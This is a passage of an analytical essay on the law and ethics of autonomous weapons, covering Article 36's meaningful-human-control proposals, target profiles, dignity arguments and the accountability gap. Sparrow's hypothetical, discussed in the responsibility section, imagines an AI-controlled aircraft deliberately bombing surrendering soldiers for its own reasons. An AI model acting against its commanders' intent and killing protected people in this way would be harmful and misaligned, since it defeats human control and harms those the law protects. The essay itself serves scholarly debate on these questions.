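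One attack may still include several strikes. A commander could lawfully send a weapon against a group of tanks in a known area without approving each shot. Moyes fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the concept of an attack until a week of strikes across a province counts as one attack with one legal assessment. An operation might then look acceptable overall even though many of its strikes would have been unlawful if judged separately.

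Additional Protocol I gives this argument some support. It forbids an attacker to bombard clearly separate military objectives as if they were one when they are in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians. No comparable rule limits the size of an attack in a desert or at sea. Moyes accepts that the law alone does not settle how large an attack may be, which is one reason he wants a new treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher would let commanders make these judgements in advance. They could accept that each attack needs a judgement and still define an attack more broadly than Moyes does.

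### The four elements

Moyes's 2016 paper expands the original three requirements into four elements. A companion paper, Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), turns these elements into possible questions for a weapons review.

A weapon's technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users must be able to predict how the weapon will respond and understand how it works, and if it breaks down, it should do so harmlessly. A mine that often stays live after it should have switched itself off fails this test. So does a weapon that changes its own target profile after launch, because it no longer uses the profile the commander approved.

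Image-recognition software is a harder case, because even its developers may not know which features of a picture trigger a match. Article 36's *Autonomy in weapons systems* (2019) suggested prohibiting target profiles built by machine learning if commanders could not know what would trigger them. Read strictly, that would exclude most weapons that find their own targets by camera. Article 36's later submission to the UN, *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), leaves the question to case-by-case evaluation. The later position is easier to defend. A commander needs to know what a weapon will strike, and thorough tests can show much of this even if nobody can explain how the software works. But they can show it only for conditions like those tested.

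The commander needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where the weapon will operate. Suppose an army tests a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles and then tells its officers that the weapon attacks armoured vehicles, when it actually attacks any hot engine. An officer who relies on that description cannot estimate the danger to civilian traffic, however carefully they think about the attack.

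**Timely judgement and the chance to intervene.** A person must decide to activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still accurate. An order based on Monday's pictures does not meet this requirement if the weapon starts searching on Thursday, after people have moved. Moyes says only that intervention may be necessary when a weapon operates for longer periods. A weapon that searches for days with no way to stop it would probably fail this test, but a sensor-fused shell that works for a few seconds could pass without an abort switch. Sharkey is stricter and wants the power to call off every attack.

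**Accountability** for an attack must cover the commander and those who built and maintained the weapon or supplied the information. An army would fail this test if it punished an operator for a bad strike but kept no record of who had approved the target profile. Moyes gives accountability only a short paragraph, and it is the least developed of the four.

The paper sets no minimum standard for any element. The 2017 questions also allow strength in one area to make up for weakness in another, so a weapon with a broad target profile might be acceptable if its user confines it to a smaller area and a shorter time.

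### Target profiles

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as a shell fired at a chosen place and time, from weapons that apply it to a "what". The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description of a target, and the weapon strikes whatever fits it.

The description never matches the user's intention exactly. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150. The first is meant for soldiers, but children and farm animals can also set it off. At the other extreme, a naval weapon that recognises the sound of a particular enemy ship may have very few false matches. Moyes therefore wants commanders to know everything that is likely to set a weapon off, including things they do not want to hit.

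Some people propose adding a second profile, of things the weapon must not attack, so that it would hold its fire if its camera detected an ambulance, for example. Moyes objects that this reverses the presumption of civilian status, since ambulances without visible markings would lose protection and civilians would have to make themselves recognisable. He is less concerned about a ship's gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the surroundings are simple and few errors are possible.

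Moyes suggests barring commanders from relying on such features when they assess the expected harm to civilians. This conflicts with Schmitt and Thurnher's idea of a weapon with a built-in ceiling on civilian deaths. Under Moyes's rule, an army could still install the ceiling as an extra safeguard, but the commander would have to assess the attack as if the ceiling might not work. The rule seems sensible for untested software, but it becomes harder to justify if years of use show that the safeguard works, because commanders would then have to ignore good evidence about the likely harm.

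### Area and time

Moyes argues that users have less control over a weapon the larger the area it covers and the longer it operates. If a commander sends the radar-hunting munition Harpy over only one square kilometre for an hour, staff can list the radars known to be there, look at recent pictures of what stands beside each, and consider what might change within the hour.

Now suppose weapons with the same sensor patrol a region of 10,000 square kilometres for a week. One munition could not stay in the air that long, but a relay of them might. If civilian transmitters that match the profile appear at a steady average rate, the expected number of false matches is:

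expected false matches = rate × area × time

The small search covers 1 square kilometre for 1 hour, and the large one covers 10,000 square kilometres for 168 hours, which is 1.68 million times as much. At an assumed rate of one false match per million square-kilometre-hours, the commander of the small search can expect 0.000001 false matches, and the commander of the large one can expect 1.68 if the patrol watches the whole region all week.

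Even without false matches, the second commander would know less about each strike. A radar that was in an empty field on Monday could be next to a clinic by Thursday. It would still be a military radar sending the same signal, but attacking it might now cause excessive civilian harm. The commander's aims may also change during the week, for example if a ceasefire begins.

Moyes limits the claim to surroundings of equal complexity, because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a few streets. The claim also requires the commander to have equally good information in both cases, which Moyes states less clearly. A headquarters with constant surveillance of a large area and a working link to its weapons could know more than a unit that launches a weapon into one square kilometre it has not seen for days. Limits on area and time are therefore only an indirect way of ensuring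 that the user knows enough, and Moyes says they do not guarantee adequate information.

### What Article 36 would ban

Article 36 wants to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Its 2019 structure covers all systems that apply force based on sensor readings when no human has evaluated the readings or set its time and place. Of these, it would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that users cannot meaningfully control. It would permit the rest if users understand them and limit where and for how long they operate.

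In its 2024 submission, the organisation says a treaty should cover defensive guns and interceptors such as Iron Dome but not prohibit them, because their users know what triggers them, can control where and when they operate, and aim them at munitions. Anti-vehicle mines, which the 2012 article had treated as unacceptable, could also be lawful under such a treaty if their users met the conditions.

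The submission also stresses that the rules should apply to a process rather than an object. An armed drone is part of an autonomous weapon when a separate computer and its sensors choose the target, but not when an operator does. This approach matches how armies combine equipment, but it leaves Article 36 with the same inspection problem as O'Connell's proposal.

### The ban on targeting people

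The ICRC supports the same prohibition, mainly for practical reasons. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapons might kill civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

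Article 36 gives further reasons in *Targeting people* (2019), a note by Maya Brehm. Whether someone is taking part in hostilities depends on their conduct and the situation, so a sensor cannot establish it just by detecting a gun. An army could reduce the risk to civilians by clearing them out of a zone, but then anyone who remained might have to prove that they were not a target. Target profiles could also reproduce prejudice. Brehm points to American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because of their behaviour, and to criticism that such methods weaken the protection of civilian men of military age. Her most basic objection is that reducing a person to data before killing them is an affront to human dignity.

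States have accepted similar restrictions before. Brehm cites the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, the stricter rules on anti-personnel mines, and the customary limits on using incendiary weapons against people.

The obvious objection is that tanks have people inside them, so it seems strange to let a weapon destroy a tank and kill its crew of four but forbid it to kill one soldier standing beside the tank. Moyes replies that he opposes profiles that represent people, not all harm to people. This makes his position consistent, but the crew also die because a sensor reading matched a pattern, so anyone who objects to death by data should find their deaths troubling too.

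The ICRC's approach is a better answer. A tank is a military objective by nature and will almost certainly still be one when the weapon strikes, but a soldier becomes protected by raising their hands or collapsing from a wound, and a sensor may miss the change. Tank crews can surrender too, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to justify different rules.

Supporters of anti-personnel weapons could then ask for an exception where no civilians are present. *Target profiles* mentions this option but says it has significant weaknesses, because clearing an area of civilians does not protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The Ukrainian quadcopters that hunted soldiers near Bakhmut had no video feed, so nobody could have seen a soldier trying to surrender. Artillery crews often cannot see that either, and the law does not ban artillery. Moyes can answer that a gunner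 at least chose the place and the moment. That matters for responsibility, but it does not make a wounded soldier safer. The case for an absolute ban is therefore weakest where there are no civilians, and there it depends more on dignity and on the danger that weapons developed for such places will be used in towns.

A ban on targeting people would also leave a gap, because an army could set its weapons to look for motorcycles or pickup trucks and kill the people using them. The drone at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians, although investigators think its software was aiming at propane tanks. For this reason, Brehm considers an anti-personnel ban insufficient by itself, and the ICRC wants to confine the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, which would exclude motorcycles. The draft the expert group considered in 2026 contained neither restriction,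 and the ICRC asked for both.

### The link-loss drone under both tests

Article 36's 2019 structure would also require the weapon to operate soon enough after the human judgement for that judgement to remain relevant. O'Connell similarly requires a human to decide close to the moment of killing, but under Article 36's structure the permitted delay depends on how quickly the facts change. On this point the organisation is closer to Schmitt and Thurnher, although they reach a very different conclusion from Article 36 about the need for new law.

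An attack drone that can carry on after losing its link shows the difference. The second, third and fourth cases below are invented variations on the Ukrainian Bumblebee flight.

| What the drone does | Last human choice before impact | O'Connell's time limit | Article 36's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses its link in the final dive on a warehouse its pilot chose | Seconds | Meets it | Acceptable |
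| Loses its link early and flies on to an isolated depot its crew has watched for days | 40 minutes | Probably fails | Probably acceptable |
| Loses sight of the chosen lorry in a busy street and strikes a similar one | Seconds | May meet it | Unacceptable |
| Searches a trench and attacks the first soldier it detects | 10 seconds | May meet it | Prohibited |

In the second case, the delay matters little to Article 36, because the crew chose the depot and have good reason to think their information is still correct. In the third, the crew decided very recently, but about a different lorry. O'Connell could reject the third and fourth cases only on the separate ground that no human chose the particular target.

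The Bumblebee passes both tests because its crew selected the building. It would also pass if the pilot had locked it on to an individual soldier and lost the link three seconds before impact. Article 36's ban applies when sensors identify the person as a target, and here the pilot identified him. Some opponents of autonomous weapons may find this uncomfortable, since nobody could have stopped the drone if the soldier had dropped his rifle after the link was lost.

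### How the campaign's demands changed

The wider campaign at first asked for something simpler. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch proposed banning every weapon that could select and engage targets without human intervention. A year later, Human Rights Watch (2013) told CCW members that a "comprehensive prohibition" was necessary and that there should always be meaningful human control over decisions to kill. By 2016, the phrase "meaningful human control" had become central to its case for the ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) defined it as control over the selection and engagement of targets.

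The structure of the demand changed in November 2019, when Stop Killer Robots published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which Human Rights Watch had prepared with a Harvard law clinic. *Key Elements* combined prohibitions with duties on the users of other weapons, and cited Moyes's paper on target profiles to support its broad scope. Human Rights Watch (2020) still presented its proposal as a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but built the treaty around keeping meaningful human control.

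The new structure was complete by the following year, when Stop Killer Robots (2021) proposed in a leaflet to regulate all weapons that use sensors to determine where and when force occurs, and to ban "killing people with sensors". Human Rights Watch (2021) called for the same broad scope, a general duty to keep meaningful human control, and bans on weapons that lack such control or that target people. Moyes later coordinated Stop Killer Robots while still working for Article 36.

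Read literally, the 2012 definition would have banned a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, which few navies would accept. The later proposals permit the gun but place new legal duties on its users. They also extend those duties to simple weapons that a debate about futuristic robots might have missed. "Ban killer robots" is easier to explain to the public than a treaty with several kinds of rule, but the new structure is a more realistic basis for negotiating with states that own missile defences.

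### Whether the phrase is too vague

*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) observes that almost everyone supports the phrase but there is little agreement on what it requires. Crootof imagines three states that endorse it. One wants an informed person to approve every action of a weapon, another is satisfied if an operator can veto attacks, and a third thinks the original programming is enough. All three could sign the same declaration without changing their plans. Several governments at the CCW had already complained that the concept was subjective and unclear.

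Crootof also doubts that more detailed definitions solve the problem. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, offered one of the best known. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, identify three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons;
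- they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful;
- designers have tested the weapon, and operators have the training to control it.

Crootof points out that states would then argue about what counts as "informed" or "enough". Unlike Article 36's components, Horowitz and Scharre's include no limit on area or duration and no chance to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre derived them from how people use existing weapons, and argued in Just Security that a usable definition must account for that practice. In a statement to CCW members, CNAS (2015) left open whether the concept was useful. "Meaningful human control" can therefore describe either a demand for new restrictions or what careful armies already do.

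Moyes answers that critics are mistaken to focus on the adjective "meaningful", because "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states worked out what it involved. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* explains that the organisation deliberately left the details open to encourage discussion and agreement. The phrase did start a discussion, and the ESIL commentary on human control notes that it attracted interest at once, unlike the calls for a preemptive ban.

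Crootof sees the same advantage. States often accept a broad principle before they agree on its content, as when they endorsed the right to life while disagreeing about abortion and the death penalty. A flexible standard can also adapt to unforeseen technology. But Crootof wants every interpretation to require at least compliance with the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. A state could not then excuse an unlawful attack by showing that a human had controlled it.

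The law of war already depends on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", so vagueness alone does not make a rule useless. But decades of military manuals, training and some court judgments have helped define those words, while "meaningful human control" has been discussed mostly in conference papers. *Magnifying human confusion*, a commentary by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law on a conference in Vienna, found that the term was still preferred there and still caused confusion. Others have tried to make it more exact. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, for example, proposes a test based on time, geography and "discernment".

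Article 36 has partly worked around the problem. Its paper *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019) says that states need not first settle what human control is. They can write rules about what users must understand and about limits on area and time. Those rules still contain words like "sufficiently", so the argument about thresholds would continue. The ban on targeting people is the clearest of the organisation's proposals because it does not depend on a definition of control. States would still have to decide, however, when a profile of a rifle or a motorcycle is really a profile of the person carrying or riding it.

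## Whether killing by machine violates human dignity

Where there are no civilians to protect, the case for banning weapons that target people depends heavily on dignity. Dignity is also the only objection to the killing itself that would still apply to a perfectly accurate machine. Such a machine would attack only people whom soldiers may lawfully kill and would never cause excessive harm to anyone else. Critics could still fear that it would make wars easier to start, but that fear applies to most modern weapons.

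Christof Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines could follow the law of war as well as people do. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether machines may hold the power of life and death even if they could follow the law that well. It mainly concerns enemy fighters, who get little sympathy in most debates about these weapons because the law already allows soldiers to kill them.

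### Four versions of the argument

Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, starts from the limits of delegated authority:

1. Killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. It is arbitrary unless a human makes an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake, in every use of force.
3. A commander may pass the authority for that decision only to another responsible person, and must then oversee that person.
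4. A machine is not a responsible person.
5. Nobody may therefore give a machine the authority to start using lethal force, however well it performs.

Asaro finds the second premise in the law of war, which he reads as imposing a duty to deliberate, much like a court's. He thinks a program that replaced judges would destroy due process, however well it performed, because people have a right to question a rule and to appeal to human understanding. If a machine became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, he would have it advise a human, who would still decide.

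The comparison with a defendant, who can answer the charge, is weak for enemy soldiers, because the law lets a soldier shoot a sleeping enemy without a hearing. Kevin Jon Heller objects in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that machines make no decisions because they only carry out targeting rules that people have given them, and that the people responsible for those rules have decided to kill. Asaro could answer that his complaint is that no human has decided to kill this particular victim, whether or not the machine decides anything.

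Heyns bases his version on human rights:

1. The right to life protects a dignified life and not only biological survival, and even a lawful target keeps the right to dignity.
2. Dignity requires others to treat each person as a separate and irreplaceable individual.
3. A fully autonomous weapon reduces a person to "the 0's and 1's of the digital code" and removes any hope of mercy.
4. It therefore violates dignity even when the target is lawful and the aim is perfect.

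He argues that human soldiers add a second threshold to every killing. The attack must be legal, and a soldier must also think it warranted in that case. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943, held his fire and escorted it to safety.

Heyns objects only to full autonomy. He might accept a weapon that enters a building to kill one commander whom a human has identified, because it would work in a confined space, strike soon after launch and spare the civilians whom a bomb would kill.

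He also compares programming a weapon with passing a law that settles in advance who may die. Human rights bodies reject mandatory death sentences because a judge must be free to consider the individual case. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, partly because it violated the dignity of the innocent passengers and crew. The court saw no such violation in shooting down an aircraft that carried only the attackers, since they were responsible for their choices. An enemy fighter is more like the attackers than the passengers, though a conscript has had much less choice.

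Robert Sparrow's article *Robots and Respect* (2016) develops an idea of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that violence in war must remain a relation between persons:

1. Enemies owe each other respect as human beings, and the rules of war rest on that respect.
2. To respect an enemy while killing them, the killer must recognise them as a person.
3. A machine recognises nobody.
4. Killing with an autonomous weapon is therefore wrong in itself.

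Sparrow concedes, in passages that Heller quotes, that a robot may be only a tool. In that case, the relation would hold between the officer who launches it and the people that officer means to kill, even if the officer cannot know who they will be. Sparrow therefore emphasizes what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse insults the dead although they feel nothing, and sending a machine to kill people may similarly treat them as vermin. Whether it does depends partly on what people generally take it to mean, so public opinion matters to his moral argument.

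O'Connell argues from what machines cannot feel:

1. A decision to take a life calls for human qualities such as compassion.
2. A machine can mimic these qualities but never experience them.
3. Respect for the victim requires a decision-maker who is capable of them.
4. A person must therefore be present when the decision to kill is made.

She compares autonomous weapons with the robots that slaughter cattle in the United States. Once someone has decided that a group of animals will die, no human conscience is involved in the killing. Her earlier rule allowed a pilot to fire from another continent, so "present" probably means that the person's mind is on the killing. No test of a machine's behaviour could disprove her second premise, because it concerns experience.

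### The religious position

The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, makes a similar argument. Pope Francis warned G7 leaders in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". That August, his representative in Geneva recalled the speech in an address to the CCW's expert group (Balestrero, 2024, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*).

Leo XIV, who became pope in 2025, has kept to this position. In early 2026, his diplomat Daniel Pacho told the UN-led Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, human moral judgement disappears and so does "the burden of responsibility" (Watkins, 2026, *Holy See*). He asked for an immediate moratorium on developing and using them (Altieri, 2026, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*).

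Leo's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, followed on 25 May. It requires lethal force to stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). This requirement is closer to Heyns's position than to Asaro's, because it covers control over the use of force but does not specify that someone must consider each victim. Both popes also argue that leaders who leave such decisions to algorithms escape the moral weight of their actions.

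Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups also signed a statement in 2023 calling for urgent action against "killer robots". Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit humanitarian worker writing on the ICRC's blog, warns that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it. Heyns similarly worried about rich countries using these weapons against poor ones.

### A soldier under artillery fire

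Suppose an artillery battery fires into a wood where enemy troops may be hiding, and a shell kills a soldier nobody saw. The gunners never considered this soldier's life, and the soldier could not ask them for mercy. Yet few people think the gunners violated human dignity.

Heller uses such examples against every version of the argument. Barrage fire covers an area without aiming at a particular target. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below.

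The example is a serious problem for Asaro if he means that someone must consider each life. He could make the weaker claim that someone must consider each use of force, as the battery commander did. But an officer who sends a drone to search the same wood for ten minutes has done that too. Sparrow has the same difficulty, because if the gunners' intention creates a relation with the people they kill, the drone operator's intention does too.

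Heyns concedes that people under attack in modern war often have no real chance of appealing to the enemy, and says only that the hope of doing so has not been completely excluded. The soldier in the wood had no more hope than the target of a machine. O'Connell can approve of the gunners because people were present at the decision to fire, but their presence did not help the victim.

Mines are an easier case for these writers because most of them condemn mines anyway. O'Connell's rule forbids them, and Asaro counts them among the precursors of autonomous weapons. LiCAS News reported that Archbishop Caccia, a Vatican diplomat, objected to mines and other weapons without proper human control on the same ground, that decisions over life and death "must not be surrendered to machines". Heyns, by contrast, thinks an army could use an anti-personnel mine lawfully in a particular case, but supports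 the ban because the risk of abuse is so high. His reason concerns consequences, so it would not apply to a mine that somehow killed only soldiers.

Someone could make the narrower objection that machines should not sort people for death, without demanding that gunners consider every soldier in a wood. The gunners aimed at a place, whereas with a drone that hunts soldiers, having certain human features is enough to get a person killed. Article 36's proposed ban on target profiles that represent people reflects this objection. But sorting can also save people. The shell would have killed a farmer in the wood as readily as a soldier, while a drone with good software might not have attacked the farmer.

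### A hateful soldier or an accurate machine

Suppose an army can send either a soldier who hates the local population or a machine that would kill fewer civilians. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, whom Heller quotes, expects most people to prefer a morally good robot to a morally bad human. Sparrow accepts that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human troops, that would be a strong reason to use them, regardless of other ethical concerns. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think machines cannot act for the right moral reasons, but allow that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh this objection.

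O'Connell would still prefer a human killer to a machine. She writes that even the most psychologically impaired person has dignity, so that person's decision respects the victim more than any mechanised slaughter. This is hard to accept when the killer thinks of the victims as vermin, because contempt is a plainer insult than a machine's lack of both respect and contempt. Her answer also makes compassion irrelevant, since she would prefer even a human killer who has none.

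Asaro argues that if a machine can reliably tell fighters from civilians, the army should use it to advise human soldiers rather than let it decide whom to kill. Remote control can also keep those soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear and stress that cause mistakes. This is the best practical answer, but it fails when the enemy jams the communications link or an attack leaves only seconds to respond.

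Heyns accepts that a ban could cost lives and calls human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low". He replies that societies already give up some safety on principle when they forbid torture and limit mass surveillance, even though either practice might prevent an attack.

The comparison with torture is imperfect. A ban on torture spares the prisoner, but a ban on autonomous weapons may not spare the enemy fighter, whom a human soldier may kill instead. Civilians would die so that the fighter could die with more dignity, and nobody has asked for their consent. Heyns answers that more is at stake than the fighter's dignity. Machines would still make some errors, and perhaps nobody would be held responsible for them. People in whose name a machine kills would lose part of their own moral agency, and a society that left the killing to machines would have less reason to avoid war. These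 concerns are serious, but most are about consequences that a government could weigh against the lives saved, so they do not support an unconditional ban.

### The idealised soldier

Heller objects more broadly that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels the gravity of killing. He argues that most soldiers in a real firefight simply want to survive. He adds that distance can also remove the burden of killing, and cites studies that found much less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. That evidence is weaker than he suggests, because such stress comes from a soldier's own danger as well as from guilt, and drone operators are rarely in danger.

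Heller also doubts that victims would rather be killed by a human than by a machine. A bayonet or a badly aimed bullet can bring a slow and terrible death, and a killer who could show pity but refuses may add to the anguish. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer more from the threat of drones than from the threat of soldiers. Heller replies that humans piloted those drones, so the evidence cannot show that autonomy makes the fear worse.

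Heyns has a good reply, because his argument requires only that mercy be possible, even if it is rare. Many pilots would have shot down the bomber that Stigler escorted, but an autonomous interceptor programmed to use all the force the law allows would do so every time. But letting humans decide also allows unusual cruelty, so Heyns's reply works only if armies can restrain cruel soldiers more reliably than they can program restraint into machines.

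Asaro replies that human failings under pressure are the wrong standard for autonomous weapons. People tend to blame a soldier less for a bad decision made in terror or without time to think, but that leniency does not justify designing weapons that decide no better. Asaro also considers it irresponsible to build systems that put people in such situations.

Heller concedes that no argument can refute someone who believes that death by machine is a greater evil than a higher risk of dying by mistake. But his examples make the belief less attractive, because much of its appeal comes from imagining a thoughtful human making the decision instead.

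### The Martens clause

A moral argument does not bind a state that rejects it. Some supporters of a ban therefore rely on the Martens clause, which refers to humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". They argue that the clause already forbids autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them, killing by machine offends against humanity, and the public condemns it. Human Rights Watch made this case at length in 2018.

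The International Court of Justice considered the Martens Clause in 1996, when the UN General Assembly asked it whether nuclear weapons were legal. The court said the clause had proved an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. But it found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaties or custom, and it did not use the clause to create one. Britain had argued that the clause does not make a weapon illegal on its own, and that any prohibition must come from another rule. Judge Shahabuddeen, who dissented, thought the clause had legal force of its own.

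In the *Kupreškić* case in 2000, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that humanity and public conscience are not independent sources of law, because state practice contradicts that idea. But it also held that judges must refer to them when a rule is not strict or precise enough.

As the tribunal read it, the clause could help a court decide how many strikes may count as one attack, but it could not outlaw a weapon that satisfies every other rule. This is the better view of the law as it stands, since no international court has banned a weapon based on the clause alone. Public conscience has done more to motivate treaties, and the preamble to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines mentions its role.

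Even on the stronger reading, someone would have to show what the public conscience requires. Human Rights Watch counts 130 states that support a binding instrument, but some of them want to prohibit autonomous weapons and others want only to regulate them.

### What the polls found

In 2013 the American political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned a survey of 1,000 Americans, of whom 55 percent opposed fully autonomous weapons and 26 percent favoured them.

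The polling company Ipsos has surveyed many more countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It told respondents that these weapons select and attack targets "without human intervention", unlike current drones, and then asked "How do you feel about the use of autonomous weapons in war?" In January 2017, 56 percent of respondents in 23 countries were opposed. In December 2018, 61 percent were opposed in 26 countries, with 22 percent in favour and 17 percent unsure. A survey of 28 countries in late 2020 again found about three in five opposed. Ipsos questioned roughly 500 to 1,000 people online in each country, so its samples in poorer countries lean towards urban, educated people.

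Given a list of reasons, two-thirds of the opponents of the weapons in the 2018 survey said that they would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is about 40 percent of everyone questioned, which is substantial support for the dignity argument but less than a majority. Opinion varied between countries, and in India more people supported the weapons than opposed them.

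In its question, Ipsos did not specify whether the weapons would attack people or incoming missiles, and it mentioned no possible benefits. Adding such details changes people's answers. In experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops.

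Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested the dignity argument more directly in an experiment with a large American sample, published in 2024. People's views depended significantly on whether they believed autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

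The dignity argument applies however accurate a machine becomes, so someone who would accept the machine once it made fewer mistakes does not hold that argument. If many people think this way, opposition may fall as the weapons improve, and a legal ban based on public conscience would become harder to defend. A treaty would be more durable, because it would still bind the states that had joined even if public opinion changed.

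## Who can be held responsible for an unlawful killing

O'Connell's objection that nobody could hold a computer accountable for killing is legal as well as moral. Courts convict people of unlawful killing only if they had a guilty mind, meaning a certain intention or awareness, which a computer lacks. If the people who built and launched the weapon had no guilty mind either, someone may die unlawfully with nobody to blame, a problem critics call the accountability gap.

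### Sparrow's argument

In his 2007 article, Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

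He thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets. Even if they gave no warning, a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict or control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

One argument for holding the commanding officer responsible is that the officer accepted a risk by launching the machine, as officers do when they fire artillery. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does. He also argues against blaming the machine, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and he doubts that a machine will ever suffer in a way that would satisfy a victim's family.

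In his view, a just war requires that someone answer for the deaths in it, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, but he argues that an army may not use a weapon if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed themselves.

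The argument depends on how independent the machine is. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so the officer who launched them remained responsible. The same seems true of a drone that compares camera images with a stored profile, because it has no reasons of its own and its errors are equipment failures. An AI agent that planned its own operations would come closer to Sparrow's example.

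### The legal version

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that an autonomous weapon could carry out a prohibited act that nobody intended or foresaw, and that the people behind the weapon would have a guilty mind only in rare cases. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) likewise says that a commander or programmer may have helped to cause an attack, but that legal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness.

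Suppose an army sends a drone like those in the Bakhmut test over a line of trenches, where its software attacks anyone who looks like an armed soldier. A soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, and the drone kills him anyway. Additional Protocol I forbids attacking a person who has surrendered if the attacker recognises the surrender or should in the circumstances. Deliberately killing such a person is a war crime.

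### The operator

The operator who launched the drone helped cause the death. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor would also have to prove that the operator knew the soldier had surrendered. Without a video feed, the operator did not know that this soldier had raised his hands, or even that he was there. The court's statute also treats people as intending a result if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", but knowing that there is a small risk does not meet that test.

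Other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowing of a risk and accepting it, as sufficient for some war crimes. An operator might be guilty under this standard if they had learned that the software could not tell raised hands from an aimed rifle and that soldiers in that trench had been surrendering all morning, but not if their instructors had said that the drone would hold its fire.

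### The commander

A prosecutor must prove the same things about the commander who ordered the flight, but commanders often know more. If each flight has a 1 percent chance of killing someone who is surrendering, the chance of at least one such death over 300 flights is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The operator of any one flight does not expect to kill a surrendering soldier, but a commander who knows the risk and orders all 300 can be almost certain that at least one will be killed. Whether a court would treat this near-certainty as knowledge is unclear. A defence lawyer could answer that any general who sends enough infantry into battle can be equally certain that one of the soldiers will commit a crime.

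Prosecutors can also use command responsibility, which punishes commanders for failing to control their subordinates. They must prove four things:

- a subordinate committed a crime;
- the commander had effective control over that subordinate;
- the commander knew of the crime or had reason to know;
- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

Human Rights Watch treats the weapon as the commander's subordinate and finds several obstacles to holding the commander responsible. A machine cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. The commander may have had no warning, may be unable to stop a weapon that acts too fast or has lost contact with its operators, and cannot punish it afterwards.

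These objections are correct, but they mostly show that a drone is not a subordinate. As Heller points out, command responsibility still applies between a commander and the human operator. If the operator launched the drone to kill prisoners, and the commander should have known and did nothing, both are guilty. The prosecutor does not have to name the operator. In the *Orić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a unit under the commander's control. But if the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

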